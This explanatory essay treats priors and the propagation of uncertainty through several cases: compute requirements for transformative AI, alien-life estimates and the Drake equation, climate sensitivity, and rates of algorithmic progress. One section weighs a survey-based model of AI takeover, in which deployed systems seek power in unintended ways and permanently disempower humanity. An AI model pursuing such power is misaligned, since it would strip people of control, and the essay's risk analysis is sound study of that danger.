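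A developer could have enough computation and still take a while to find the right way of using it. So instead of making the simplest correction, which would be to delete the probability below 10²⁵ FLOP and rescale the rest, Epoch AI assumed that transformative AI arrives at random, at a rate that rises with the size of training runs. If the requirement is T, the expected rate for runs of size C is (C/T)^0.3 arrivals per year, or one per year when runs reach T. The update covered eight years of runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP, two at 10²³ and one at 10²⁵.

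Under these assumptions, the chance of seeing no transformative AI by then would be only 0.2% if the requirement were 10²³ FLOP, 22% if it were 10²⁵, and 95% if it were 10³⁰. The update therefore almost eliminates values well below 10²⁵, reduces the credence in values close to it, and hardly affects values well above it.

Epoch AI also made an adjustment in the opposite direction. It regarded the Direct Approach as giving a soft upper bound, since someone might find a method that needs less compute than training a model to imitate human reasoning. It therefore multiplied each estimate's distance from 10²⁵, in orders of magnitude, by five sevenths, which lowers an estimate of 10³² to 10³⁰. The five sevenths is purely a judgment, whereas the update on non-occurrence follows from a stated model of how AI arrives, though its exponent of 0.3 is also a choice.

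### Log-normal distributions and mixtures

A log-normal distribution avoids the log-uniform's sharp edges because its credence tails off gradually on both sides. If 90% of the credence lies between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the median is 10¹⁵, as with the log-uniform prior, but the mean is about 5×10¹⁶, nearly five times as high, because of the tail above 10¹⁷. That tail is still so thin that the chance of the requirement exceeding 10²¹ is less than one in two million, and nothing in Carlsmith's report would justify that much confidence.

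*AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, drew criticism for its choice of a log-normal. Its timelines forecast estimated how long it takes for the length of tasks that AI can complete to double. For a later stage of progress, it gave this doubling time a log-normal distribution with a 10% chance of being under half a month and a 10% chance of being over 18 months. Critics objected that a log-normal gives too much probability to extremely short doubling times. They proposed an inverse Gaussian, another skewed distribution, with the same mean and variance.

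The forecasters replied that the two curves looked much alike, and over most of the range they do. The chance of a doubling time under half a month is 10% with the log-normal and 12% with the inverse Gaussian. The curves differ much only at the extreme, where the chance of a doubling time under three days is about 0.75% with the log-normal and about 0.03% with the inverse Gaussian.

The critics had a better point about the width. When the model moved from its earlier doubling time to this later one, the distribution became much wider. Although the mean rose from about five months to eight, the 10th percentile fell from two and a half months to half a month. Some of the model's fastest forecasts therefore came from the forecasters being less sure about the later stage, not from any evidence that progress would be quick.

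A single smooth distribution also poorly represents the beliefs of someone who is unsure which of several separate hypotheses is true. Suppose an analyst is 90% confident that modelling spikes is enough to match the brain, which would put the requirement between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷, and 10% confident that the chemistry inside cells is essential, which would put it between 10²¹ and 10²⁵. A mixture gives each hypothesis its own log-uniform distribution and weights them 90 to 10. The median is about 1.7×10¹⁵. The mean is about 10²³, nearly all of it from the less likely hypothesis.

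Evidence also changes a mixture differently from a single log-uniform prior. If the performance of AI systems showed that no cognitive task needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, this would eliminate the chemistry hypothesis from the mixture and return the median to 10¹⁵. Cutting off a single log-uniform prior over 10¹³ to 10²⁵ at 10²¹ would instead give a median of 10¹⁷.

Deleting the values that evidence has ruled out and scaling up the others in proportion can give the wrong answer. Suppose a new algorithm has a 50% chance of working, which would make a project cheap. If it fails, the cost will be moderate if a factory can make a certain chip and high if it can't, and these are equally likely. The initial credences in a low, moderate and high cost are then 50%, 25% and 25%. News that the factory can make the chip rules out a high cost, and scaling up in proportion would raise the credence in a low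 cost to 67%. But the factory has nothing to do with the algorithm, so that credence should stay at 50%. Writing the hypotheses out separately makes this mistake easier to avoid.

Davidson's final estimate used a mixture, with 30% weight each on counting trials in years, in researchers' working years and in computation, and 10% on AGI being impossible. He then adjusted the weights by how well each component had predicted the lack of AGI so far. If two components start with equal weight, and the probability of what happened was 50% under one and 25% under the other, their weights become two thirds and one third.

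### A prior with almost no floor

The physicist Max Tegmark used a log-uniform prior to argue that humanity is probably alone in the observable universe. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences* (Lacki 2016) gives a slightly altered version of the argument. The observable universe contains roughly 10²¹ rocky planets. If the probability that intelligence evolves on such a planet is above 10⁻²¹, there are probably other intelligences. Nobody knows even the order of magnitude of this probability, so Tegmark spreads credence evenly over its logarithm. But there is no reason to end the prior at 10⁻²¹, or even at 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The further down it extends, the smaller the share of it that lies above 10⁻²¹, and the more likely it is that we are alone.

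Lacki objects that someone who holds this prior would be impossible to persuade. He imagines a survey of ten billion planets that reports one civilization, and a log-uniform prior whose lower limit is 10 to the power −10¹⁰⁰. Even if the chance of a false report were only 10⁻⁹⁰, someone with this prior would have a credence of about 10⁻¹⁰ that the discovery was real. No actual survey could be nearly that reliable, since there is always some chance of fraud or hallucination.

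Lacki's alternative starts from why people disagree about the probability of intelligence. Suppose intelligence requires N independent conditions, each with a one-in-two chance of holding. Its probability is then 2⁻ᴺ, which is about one in a thousand for ten conditions and about 10⁻³⁰ for a hundred. Optimists think a few conditions matter, while pessimists think thousands do. If N is uncertain by orders of magnitude, a log-uniform prior on N is natural. The result is roughly uniform in the logarithm of the logarithm of the probability, so Lacki calls it the log log prior. It gives about as much credence to the range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ as to the range from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

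To keep the prior finite when the probability P is close to 1, he makes it uniform in ln(1 − ln P). The chance that other civilizations exist in the observable universe is then approximately the share of this scale on which P is larger than one divided by the number of planets. Lacki takes one floor from the number of possible genomes and another from the number of possible states of the observable universe. The table compares the two priors for about 5×10²⁰ planets:

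| Smallest probability allowed | Not alone, log-uniform prior | Not alone, log log prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 21% | 71% |
| 10 to the power −1.7×10⁹ (genomes) | 1 in 80 million | 18% |
| 10 to the power −10¹²² (states of the universe) | about 10⁻¹²¹ | 1.4% |

The log log prior still depends on the floor, but far less, and evidence can change it. In the imaginary survey, someone using this prior would become about 95% confident that the discovery was real if the chance of a false report were one in 100,000, and about 15% confident if it were one in 1,000.

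Lacki's prior also has arbitrary features. The base of the logarithm slightly affects the result, as does the choice of what counts as a separate opportunity for intelligence to evolve, such as a planet or a comet. Depending on his assumptions, the chance that we are not alone ranges from 1.4% to 47%. The model of N conditions is itself a theory about how intelligence arises. Sandberg and colleagues approached the same question by giving each step towards a detectable civilization its own distribution.

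### The dispute over climate sensitivity

Climate scientists have argued about which prior to use for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. This quantity has direct consequences for policy, and the choice of prior has changed the conclusions even though the plausible values span little more than one order of magnitude.

Many studies put a uniform prior on climate sensitivity, S. Others put one on the feedback parameter, λ, which measures how much more heat the Earth loses to space for each degree of warming. The two are related by S = 3.7/λ. A uniform prior on S between 0.37 and 10 °C gives a 52% prior probability that S is above 5 °C. A uniform prior on λ between 0.37 and 10, which covers the same range of S, gives 4%.

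Annan and Hargreaves (2020), in *Bayesian deconstruction of climate sensitivity estimates using simple models*, applied both to a single estimate of λ, which other researchers had derived from satellite measurements of the Earth's heat balance. They also tried a half-Cauchy prior, which declines slowly towards high values and has no upper limit:

| Prior | 5–95% range for climate sensitivity |
|---|---|
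| Uniform in λ | 1.1–3.2 °C |
| Half-Cauchy | 1.2–5.2 °C |
| Uniform in S | 1.2–6.9 °C |

The lower ends agree, but the upper ends differ by a factor of two. A government that wanted to be 95% confident of staying below some level of warming would need much stricter emission limits under the uniform prior on S. Annan and Hargreaves found no principled basis for that prior, and its results depend on its upper limit of 10 °C, which they also consider hard to justify. With this measurement, raising that limit would raise the estimated sensitivity indefinitely.

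A log-uniform prior avoids part of the problem, because if a quantity is log-uniform, so is its reciprocal, but it still needs limits. With the same limits and measurement, it gives a range of roughly 1.1 to 4.4 °C whether one starts from S or from λ.

More evidence has since reduced the influence of the prior. *An assessment of Earth's climate sensitivity using multiple lines of evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020) combined the physics of feedbacks with the historical record and evidence from past climates. Its 66% range for climate sensitivity was 2.6 to 3.9 °C, and this stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C under plausible changes in its assumptions.

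### Can a prior express ignorance?

Some climate scientists defended the uniform prior on S as a neutral statement of ignorance. Annan and Hargreaves reply that pure ignorance has no place in Bayesian reasoning, because the same argument would support a uniform prior on λ, which gives a different answer. Their objection also applies to the log-uniform prior. That prior stays log-uniform when you change units or take the reciprocal, but not when you convert a probability into the number of conditions behind it, which is why Tegmark and Lacki disagree.

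One reply is that some priors are still less arbitrary than others, and that a formal rule can identify them. The argument from units is one such rule. Another, also due to Jeffreys, bases the prior on how the measurement works, to give the data as much influence as possible. Annan and Hargreaves object that this rule can assign zero probability to possibilities that can't be detected from the data. This would be a serious fault in a prior for rare disasters, because the possibilities that matter may have left no trace in the record.

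Frame, Booth et al. (2005), in *Constraining climate forecasts*, agree that estimates of climate sensitivity depend critically on the prior, and propose choosing it according to the forecast's purpose. For predicting warming during the 21st century, they arrive at a 5–95% range of 1.4 to 4.1 °C. This approach works when a forecast has one clear purpose. A planner concerned with a much longer period could need a different prior, and would then have a different estimate of the same physical quantity.

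Annan and Hargreaves prefer a prior based on existing knowledge to one meant to be neutral. In their example, someone estimates a man's height by timing a stone as it falls from the level of his head, using a stopwatch that is typically off by a quarter of a second. With no other information, a reading of 0.6 seconds implies a 16% chance that the man is less than 60 centimetres tall. For anyone who starts from the known heights of adult men, the reading adds almost nothing. Davidson's comparison with past research projects takes the same approach, though his evidence is much weaker than a table of heights.

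Where even weak evidence is lacking, Annan and Hargreaves recommend stating the prior openly and repeating the calculation with other priors. For the event that has not happened in 80 years, that would mean reporting chances of 5%, 19% and 55% for the next century. Some decision rules can use several priors at once. If a rule needs a single probability, someone has to decide how much credence to give a yearly rate below one in 10,000, and 80 years without the event provide almost no evidence for making that decision.

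## Carrying the uncertainty through a calculation

Many estimates multiply several uncertain inputs, and the quickest method is to multiply the best guesses for each. Sandberg and colleagues use an invented example to show how misleading this can be. Suppose that nine factors multiply to give the probability that a civilization arises around a star, and that all you know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the product is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that makes 100 civilizations on average. The chance that there are none is e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 3.7×10⁻⁴⁴, so an empty galaxy would be very hard to explain.

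When Sandberg and colleagues let each factor vary over its whole range, the galaxy came out empty 21% of the time.

The mean of a product of independent factors equals the product of their means, so the average number of civilizations is 100 either way. But the distribution is very lopsided. The median is only about 9, the highest tenth of the possibilities accounts for about three quarters of the mean, and in about a quarter of cases the expected number is below one. If the expected number is N, the chance of an empty galaxy is about e⁻ᴺ, which is almost zero at 100 but 37% at 1. Averaging this chance over the distribution of N gives 21%. The blogger Scott Alexander offers a simpler case, in which God flips a coin and creates ten billion alien civilizations on heads and none on tails. The mean is five billion, but there is a 50% chance that there are none.

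### Monte Carlo simulation

The 21% comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst draws a random value for each input from its distribution, runs the calculation with those values and records the result. After thousands of repetitions, the recorded results approximate the distribution of the answer. With 10,000 draws, an estimate of 21% is typically off by about 0.4 percentage points. More draws reduce this sampling error, but they don't correct errors from badly chosen distributions. Rare outcomes need more draws, since a one-in-a-million result will usually not appear in 10,000.

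The uncertainty in a product of independent factors can be estimated roughly by hand. Their logarithms add, and so do the variances of those logarithms. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, a log-uniform factor that spans *w* orders of magnitude has a variance of *w*²/12. For ten such factors that each span one order of magnitude, the central 90% of the product spans only about three orders of magnitude. Multiplying all the low ends together, and then all the high ends, gives a range of ten orders of magnitude, which badly overstates the uncertainty because the factors will hardly ever all be low or all be high.

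On a log scale, one factor that spans ten orders of magnitude contributes ten times as much variance as ten independent factors that each span one. A single very uncertain input can therefore account for most of the uncertainty in the result, however carefully the analyst has estimated the others.

### The Drake equation

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was. The galaxy has so many stars that even a modest chance of intelligent life around each one should have produced many civilizations, yet nobody has seen any sign of them. This is the Fermi paradox. Discussions of it usually rely on the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate the number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way. Published estimates run from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64% of them are above 100. Sandberg and colleagues replaced the single values with distributions:

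| Factor | Distribution |
|---|---|
| Stars formed per year | Log-uniform, 1 to 100 |
| Share of stars with planets | Log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 |
| Habitable planets per system with planets | Log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 |
| Share of habitable planets where life begins | Calculated from a log-normal rate: median of one origin of life per planet, standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude |
| Share of those where intelligence evolves | Log-uniform, 0.001 to 1 |
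| Share of intelligent civilizations that are detectable | Log-uniform, 0.01 to 1 |
| Years for which a civilization stays detectable | Log-uniform, 100 to 10 billion |

In the paper, these distributions give a mean of 27 million civilizations and a median of 0.32. The chance that the expected number is below one, which the paper uses as the chance that we are alone in the galaxy, is 52%. There is a 38% chance that it is below 10⁻¹⁰, which would probably make us alone in the observable universe. With probabilities this high, anyone who accepts these distributions has no paradox to explain.

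As a check, they repeated the calculation using published estimates of each factor instead of their own distributions. They drew one estimate at random for each factor, multiplied them together, and repeated this many times. The mean was 53 million civilizations and the median was 100, with a 30% chance of fewer than one.

The check has two weaknesses. First, Sandberg and colleagues note that much of the disagreement about habitable planets is about which requirements belong under "habitable" and which under "life begins". An author who puts a strict requirement under "habitable" will give a low figure there and a higher one for "life begins". Combining that low figure with the "life begins" figure of someone who did the reverse counts the requirement twice, which makes the spread too wide. Second, the lowest published values are questionable, since a critic who looked up six of them found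 that four did not match their sources.

### The origin of life

The fourth factor is by far the most uncertain. Sandberg and colleagues treat the origin of life as a chance event with some rate per year and per unit volume of suitable chemicals. They consider the time available uncertain by about three orders of magnitude and the volume by at least 20. The rate is far more uncertain, because nobody knows how complex the first self-copying molecules had to be, and the chance of forming a molecule at random falls exponentially with its size. They use 200 orders of magnitude as a conservative estimate of the combined uncertainty.

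With a distribution that wide, life begins either on most habitable planets or on almost none. There is about a 47% chance that it begins on fewer than one in 10,000, and about a 42% chance that it begins on fewer than one in ten billion. Sandberg and colleagues found that moving the median up by ten orders of magnitude had only a minor effect. Uncertainty in this factor alone leaves a 41% chance of fewer than one civilization in the galaxy, even with the other six factors fixed at their most optimistic published values.

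A narrower distribution for this one factor largely removes the effect. If the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins is log-uniform between 1% and 100%, and the rest of the table stays the same, the chance of fewer than one civilization in the galaxy drops to about 20%. The expected number can't be less than 10⁻⁷, so the chance that it is below 10⁻¹⁰ falls to zero.

The main argument for a narrow range is that life appeared soon after the Earth became habitable. Lineweaver and Davis argued in 2002 that this makes it 95% likely that life begins on at least 13% of similar planets. *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) objects that such conclusions depend on an overconfident prior. A uniform prior on the share of planets with life gives only 0.1% credence to shares below one in a thousand. The paper favors a prior that allows for uncertainty about the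 order of magnitude.

The physicist Brandon Carter had raised a more basic doubt in 1983. Observers can only find themselves on a planet where life began, so in his view the existence of life on Earth is not evidence of how often it begins. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) discusses two recent papers in which Whitmire argues that it is. While the dispute is unsettled, a very wide distribution is easier to defend than a narrow one, but no evidence shows that 50 orders of magnitude is the right standard deviation.

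The width of the distributions also determines how much we can learn from finding no other civilizations. Sandberg and colleagues updated their distributions on several versions of this evidence. Finding no civilization around 1,000 stars raises the chance that we are alone in the galaxy from 52% to only 53%. If nobody has ever settled our part of the galaxy, the chance rises to 99.6%. In that case, the median share of planets where life begins falls from 0.64 to 3×10⁻³⁸, but the median lifetime of a civilization stays at about a million years. The lack of settlement is therefore strong evidence that life is rare, but very weak evidence that civilizations like ours soon destroy themselves.

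### Factors that move together

These simulations draw each factor independently. If the nine factors in the invented example always had the same value as one another, still between 0 and 0.2, the mean number of civilizations would rise from 100 to 5,120, because the high values would coincide. The low values would coincide too, so the chance of an empty galaxy would rise from 21% to 28%. If the factors tended to offset one another, the distribution would become narrower.

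In reality, the factors could be correlated, for example if life spreads from planet to planet or if gamma-ray bursts sterilize many planets at once. Sandberg and colleagues tested both possibilities and found modest effects. Correlations make little difference when a single factor, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, accounts for most of the uncertainty, but they matter much more when several factors are about equally uncertain.

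### The probability of a single event

The uncertain quantity in the Drake equation is a number of civilizations, but in other problems it is a probability, such as the chance that a new type of reactor will fail. In *Uncertainty about Probability*, Howard (1988) used nuclear plants as his example and gave a rule for such cases. If you have a distribution over what the probability might be, the probability to assign to a single occurrence is the mean of that distribution.

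Suppose that one machine has a 50% chance of failing when you switch it on. Another is equally likely to be of a good type, which fails 1% of the time, or a bad type, which fails 99% of the time. For a bet on what happens the first time you switch them on, the two machines are equivalent. They differ once you use them repeatedly:

| Outcome | Known 50% | Even mix of 1% and 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Fails the first time | 50% | 50% |
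| Fails at least once in ten uses | 99.9% | 55% |
| Fails all ten times | 0.1% | 45% |
| Fails the second time, after failing the first | 50% | 98% |

A regulator who licenses a hundred reactors of the same design needs the whole distribution, because a flaw in the design would affect all of them. The distribution also matters to anyone who can gather information before acting. An inspection that identified the second machine's type would be worth paying for, but there is nothing comparable to find out about the first.

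Many people treat the two kinds of 50% differently even for a single bet. *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) traces the problem to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1921 compared an urn known to hold equal numbers of black and white balls with one whose contents are unknown. He thought the probability of drawing white was one half for both, but that the argument for this had more "weight" for the known urn. Daniel Ellsberg made the example famous in 1961, and it has become a standard challenge to the idea that one number can represent a belief. For people who do use one number, Howard's rule specifies which number to use.

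Using the mean instead of the median can change how one reads a simulation. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026) models planets that pass through four stages, from no life to a "Space Age" in which they can send and receive signals. It draws the average length of each stage from log-uniform distributions and calculates the chance that Earth would have received a signal in the past 65 years. The median chance is below 42% if 60% of stars have a habitable planet, and below 7% if 10% do. The paper concludes that the silence is not much of a paradox. But most of the calculated chances are near 0 or near 1, so a median of 7% is compatible with a mean above 30%. For someone who accepts the paper's inputs, the mean is the probability that we would have received a signal by now.

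### A six-step model of AI catastrophe

Alex Bates's 2022 essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* applied the method of Sandberg and colleagues to the chance that an out-of-control AI causes an existential catastrophe. Bates entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder that put this chance at 15% if AGI is built. The fund had said that an estimate of 3%, for example, would make it change direction.

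Bates started from a model that Carlsmith published in 2021. In it, an AI catastrophe by 2070 requires six things:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced AI systems that can plan and act strategically.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that behave as intended are much harder to build than systems that don't but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways that nobody intended.
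5. This grows until humanity has permanently lost power.
6. The outcome is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step given the earlier steps, then multiplied the probabilities to get about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to about 10%.

Because the contest asked about the risk once AGI exists, Bates dropped the first step. He added one to exclude cases in which people deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe. He then surveyed 42 readers of online forums where AI risk is a common topic:

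| Step, given the ones before it | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI receives inputs that let it do great damage | 85.1% |
| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
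| **Product** | **18.7%** |

Next he ran 5,000 simulations. In each, he picked one respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplied the six answers. About half of the products were below 3%. He summarized them with the geometric mean of odds, which came to 1.6%.

The odds of an event are its probability *p* divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, or *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. The geometric mean of *n* odds is the *n*th root of their product, *G*, which converts back to a probability of *G*/(1 + *G*). For probabilities of 1% and 99%, the result is 50%, the same as the arithmetic mean. For 1% and 49%, it is 9%, although the arithmetic mean is 25%.

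### Six answers from one survey

The same survey supports very different figures, depending on the order of the steps and the type of average:

| Method | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Average each step by geometric mean of odds, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Average each step by arithmetic mean, then multiply | 9.74% |
| Simulate, then take the arithmetic mean of the products | 9.65% |
| Simulate, then take the geometric mean of odds of the products | 1.6% |
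| Multiply each respondent's own answers, then take the arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Multiply each respondent's own answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |

The second and third figures nearly agree because the simulation draws the steps independently, so the mean of the products equals the product of the means, apart from sampling noise and some missing answers. Running the simulation doesn't change the estimated probability of a single catastrophe, because the product is already that probability and only needs to be averaged. It had an enormous effect in the Fermi case because the chance of an empty galaxy is a steeply curved function of the number of civilizations.

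The first figure is higher than the second because the geometric mean of odds gives great weight to answers close to 100%. For example, the arithmetic mean of 50%, 99% and 99.99% is 83%, while the geometric mean of their odds is equivalent to 99%.

The 17.3% is higher than the 9.65% mainly because respondents who gave a high answer to one question tended to give high answers to others, and the simulation removes that correlation. In an extreme case, if one person gives every step 10% and another gives every step 99%, their own products are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Mixing their answers at random gives an average of 2.6%. Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the inputs are correlated, but he judged the correlations in his survey too weak to overturn his conclusion. If the correlations reflect real connections between the steps, an analyst should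 preserve them, but if they only reflect some people's general optimism or pessimism, there is a case for removing them.

### Objections and replies

Critics objected most strongly to the choice of average. In about 5% of the simulations, the risk was 50% or more. If there really is a 5% chance of living in such a world, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, so the total cannot be 1.6%. The choice also affects the decision, since 1.6% is below the 3% that the Future Fund had mentioned and 9.65% is well above it.

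Suppose a bet wins $80 or loses $20, and the chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The arithmetic mean of the two chances is 25%, which implies an average gain of $5. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to a chance of 9%, which implies an average loss of $11. Someone who used the geometric mean to decide would turn down bets that make money on average.

Bates replied that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean of odds and that his main point was to look at the whole distribution instead of any average. A separate argument supports using the geometric mean of odds to combine different people's forecasts, but it depends on evidence about how well pooled forecasts perform. If someone treats the 5,000 results as equally likely possible worlds, however, Howard's rule requires the arithmetic mean.

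A few extreme answers also had a large influence. An answer of 0.1% for one step greatly lowers every simulated product that includes it, and answers to other steps cannot compensate because none can exceed 100%. When a critic suggested removing the most extreme tenth of the responses, Bates tried it, and the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to about 7%. He accepted this as an important limitation that he had overlooked, but still thought the remaining results favored low-risk worlds.

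The model's structure also lowers the result, because catastrophe requires every step to occur. If someone who knew nothing gave each of six steps a random probability between 10% and 90%, the implied risk would average 1.6%. If the six steps were instead things that must all go right to avoid a catastrophe, the same random answers would imply an average risk of 98.4%. Critics who believed that AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways therefore thought the model was biased from the start.

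Bates answered that Carlsmith's was the only model with explicit probabilities he could find, and that people who preferred another structure should publish one. He also merged some of the steps to leave four, which hardly changed the geometric mean of odds. The exact number of steps therefore isn't critical, but the four-step version still assumes that all of them must occur. As Bates acknowledges, the model also assumes that only one AGI is ever built. If humanity had to get through ten, each with an independent 1.6% risk, the total risk would be 15%.

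His best defense is that we may be able to learn which case we are in before acting. A homeowner might think their house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year, then hear from a builder that houses wired by a certain electrician have a 50% chance and all others 1%. The homeowner should find out who did the wiring, then either replace it or stop worrying. Similarly, Bates recommends spending much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. He suggests starting with whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power. At that step, the 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert put the chance of humanity losing at 75.9% on average, compared with 57.0% for the whole group.

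Critics replied that the house example works because the wiring is already there to inspect. A spread of survey answers is harder to interpret. Suppose a quarter of respondents think a step almost impossible and the rest think it almost certain. They may disagree about a fixed fact, such as how hard it is to make AI safe, which research could reveal but not change. Or they may disagree about something people can still influence, such as whether only companies that can afford careful safety work will be able to build AGI. The survey answers would look the same in both cases, but in the second, money spent on changing the outcome could do more good than money spent on predicting it.

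## Handling conflicting measurements: the pace of algorithmic progress

Survey answers about the chance of an AI catastrophe differ widely, which is unsurprising because nobody can measure it. Researchers have measured the pace of algorithmic progress many times, but their estimates also differ by orders of magnitude, from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year in Epoch AI's 2026 review. Using the wrong rate can lead to wrong forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability, or of how long a legal limit on training computation will work.

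### How the measurement works

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, such as a certain test score, falls over time. If one model needed 10²⁴ FLOP of training to get that score, and a year later another needed 10²³, the requirement fell tenfold in a year. Researchers can also express this gain as effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference year. After a tenfold gain, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP has an effective compute of 10²⁵ FLOP. The word "algorithmic" is loose, because most estimates also count gains from better training data.

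Different papers state the rate in different units. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, it falls by log₁₀ g orders of magnitude a year and halves every 3.6 / log₁₀ g months:

| Fall per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 0.04 | 7.3 years |
| 2.8-fold | 0.45 | 8 months |
| 6-fold | 0.78 | 4.6 months |
| 20-fold | 1.30 | 2.8 months |
| 60-fold | 1.78 | 2 months |
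| 300-fold | 2.48 | 1.5 months |

Orders of magnitude per year are the easiest unit to work with because they can be added across years. Over five years, the highest rate in the table gives 12.4 orders of magnitude of progress and the lowest gives 0.2.

### The main estimates

Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that by 2019 developers could match the image recognition accuracy of AlexNet, a neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, with 1/44 of the training computation. The computation needed fell about 1.7-fold a year. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold fall a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reviews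 both results and then offers a different explanation of the second.

Estimates from newer models are higher. Ho and colleagues, whose sixfold figure appeared earlier, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score C for each model. They assumed that

C = k ln F + b,

where F is the training computation in FLOP, k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models in each generation shared the same training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

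Because k is in the denominator of an exponent, small errors in it have large effects. The estimated yearly fall is fourfold using only the Llama 2 models and twentyfold using only the Llama 3.1 models. With statistical error included, the estimates range from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold.

Ho and colleagues also estimated the rate directly from the data. They took narrow bands of capability and tracked the least computation that had produced a model in each band. Across ten bands, the computation needed fell by between 2-fold and 400-fold a year. The band from 1.2 to 1.5 on their scale gave 400-fold, while the overlapping band from 1.4 to 1.7 gave 10-fold. The median of the ten rates is 10, the geometric mean is 15 and the arithmetic mean is 79.

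Each band contained only 6 to 12 models, so one unusual model could change the slope greatly. For example, GPT-5 was released about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training computation. If computation fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. Ho and colleagues mention this case as a warning and trust their sixfold estimate more than the direct readings.

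The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, applied a similar direct method to models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each capability level, the paper draws a line through the models that reached it with less computation than any earlier model. By the median slope, the computation needed fell 16-fold a year. A weighted mean, with weights the author chose by judgment, was 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or about 60-fold. The author's forecast for the following year, which also took account of earlier research, was lower, at 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

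Epoch AI's review gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, though its author adds that these numbers might change from one day to the next. A case study in the review suggests a slower pace of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. It found that gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, used about as much training computation as GPT-3 but did much better on a widely used test of general knowledge.

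### What one developer disclosed

These studies rely on outside estimates of training computation, but in December 2026 Anthropic released some of its own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, that public estimates had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Ho and colleagues' figures support this last claim, though less strongly. Leading models gained 0.55 points a year on their scale, and would have gained about 0.3 points from better algorithms and data with no increase in computation.

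If outsiders overestimate how much computation the newest models used, they underestimate algorithmic progress. Suppose two models reach the same score two years apart, and analysts think the later one used three times as much computation as it really did. The computation needed to reach that score then fell by a factor three times larger than they think, and their estimate of the yearly rate is too low by a factor of √3, or about 1.7.

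Kaplan's article is mainly about pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its developer trains it further to solve problems and follow instructions. Models with similar loss can have different test scores. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, so a measure of progress based on loss would miss the improvement. Loss can also improve faster than capabilities. Since the start of 2026, OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster than before, but capability measures have not accelerated to match.

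### Catching up and moving ahead

The term "algorithmic progress" often covers two kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the computation needed to reproduce an ability that some model already has. Frontier progress is how much further the best developers can get with a given amount of computation. MIRI measured catch-up progress, while the sixfold figure from Ho and colleagues is closer to frontier progress.

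Catching up can be faster because a developer can train a smaller model on the leading model's output, which is called distillation. A developer at the frontier has no better model to copy. Epoch AI's review cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training computation. But distillation may explain less of the gap than this example suggests. When Ho and colleagues added the known distilled models to their data, their central estimate fell from sixfold to fivefold. Since developers don't always reveal when they use distillation, some distilled models may have been in the original data too.

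The measured pace also depends on the starting point. If the first model to reach some level of performance made up for weak algorithms with a lot of extra computation, the next few models will seem to show rapid progress. The computation needed to reach that level really does fall, which helps in predicting how soon others can build a model like the first, but the drop is weak evidence of how fast the most efficient developers are improving.

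### Gains that grow with scale

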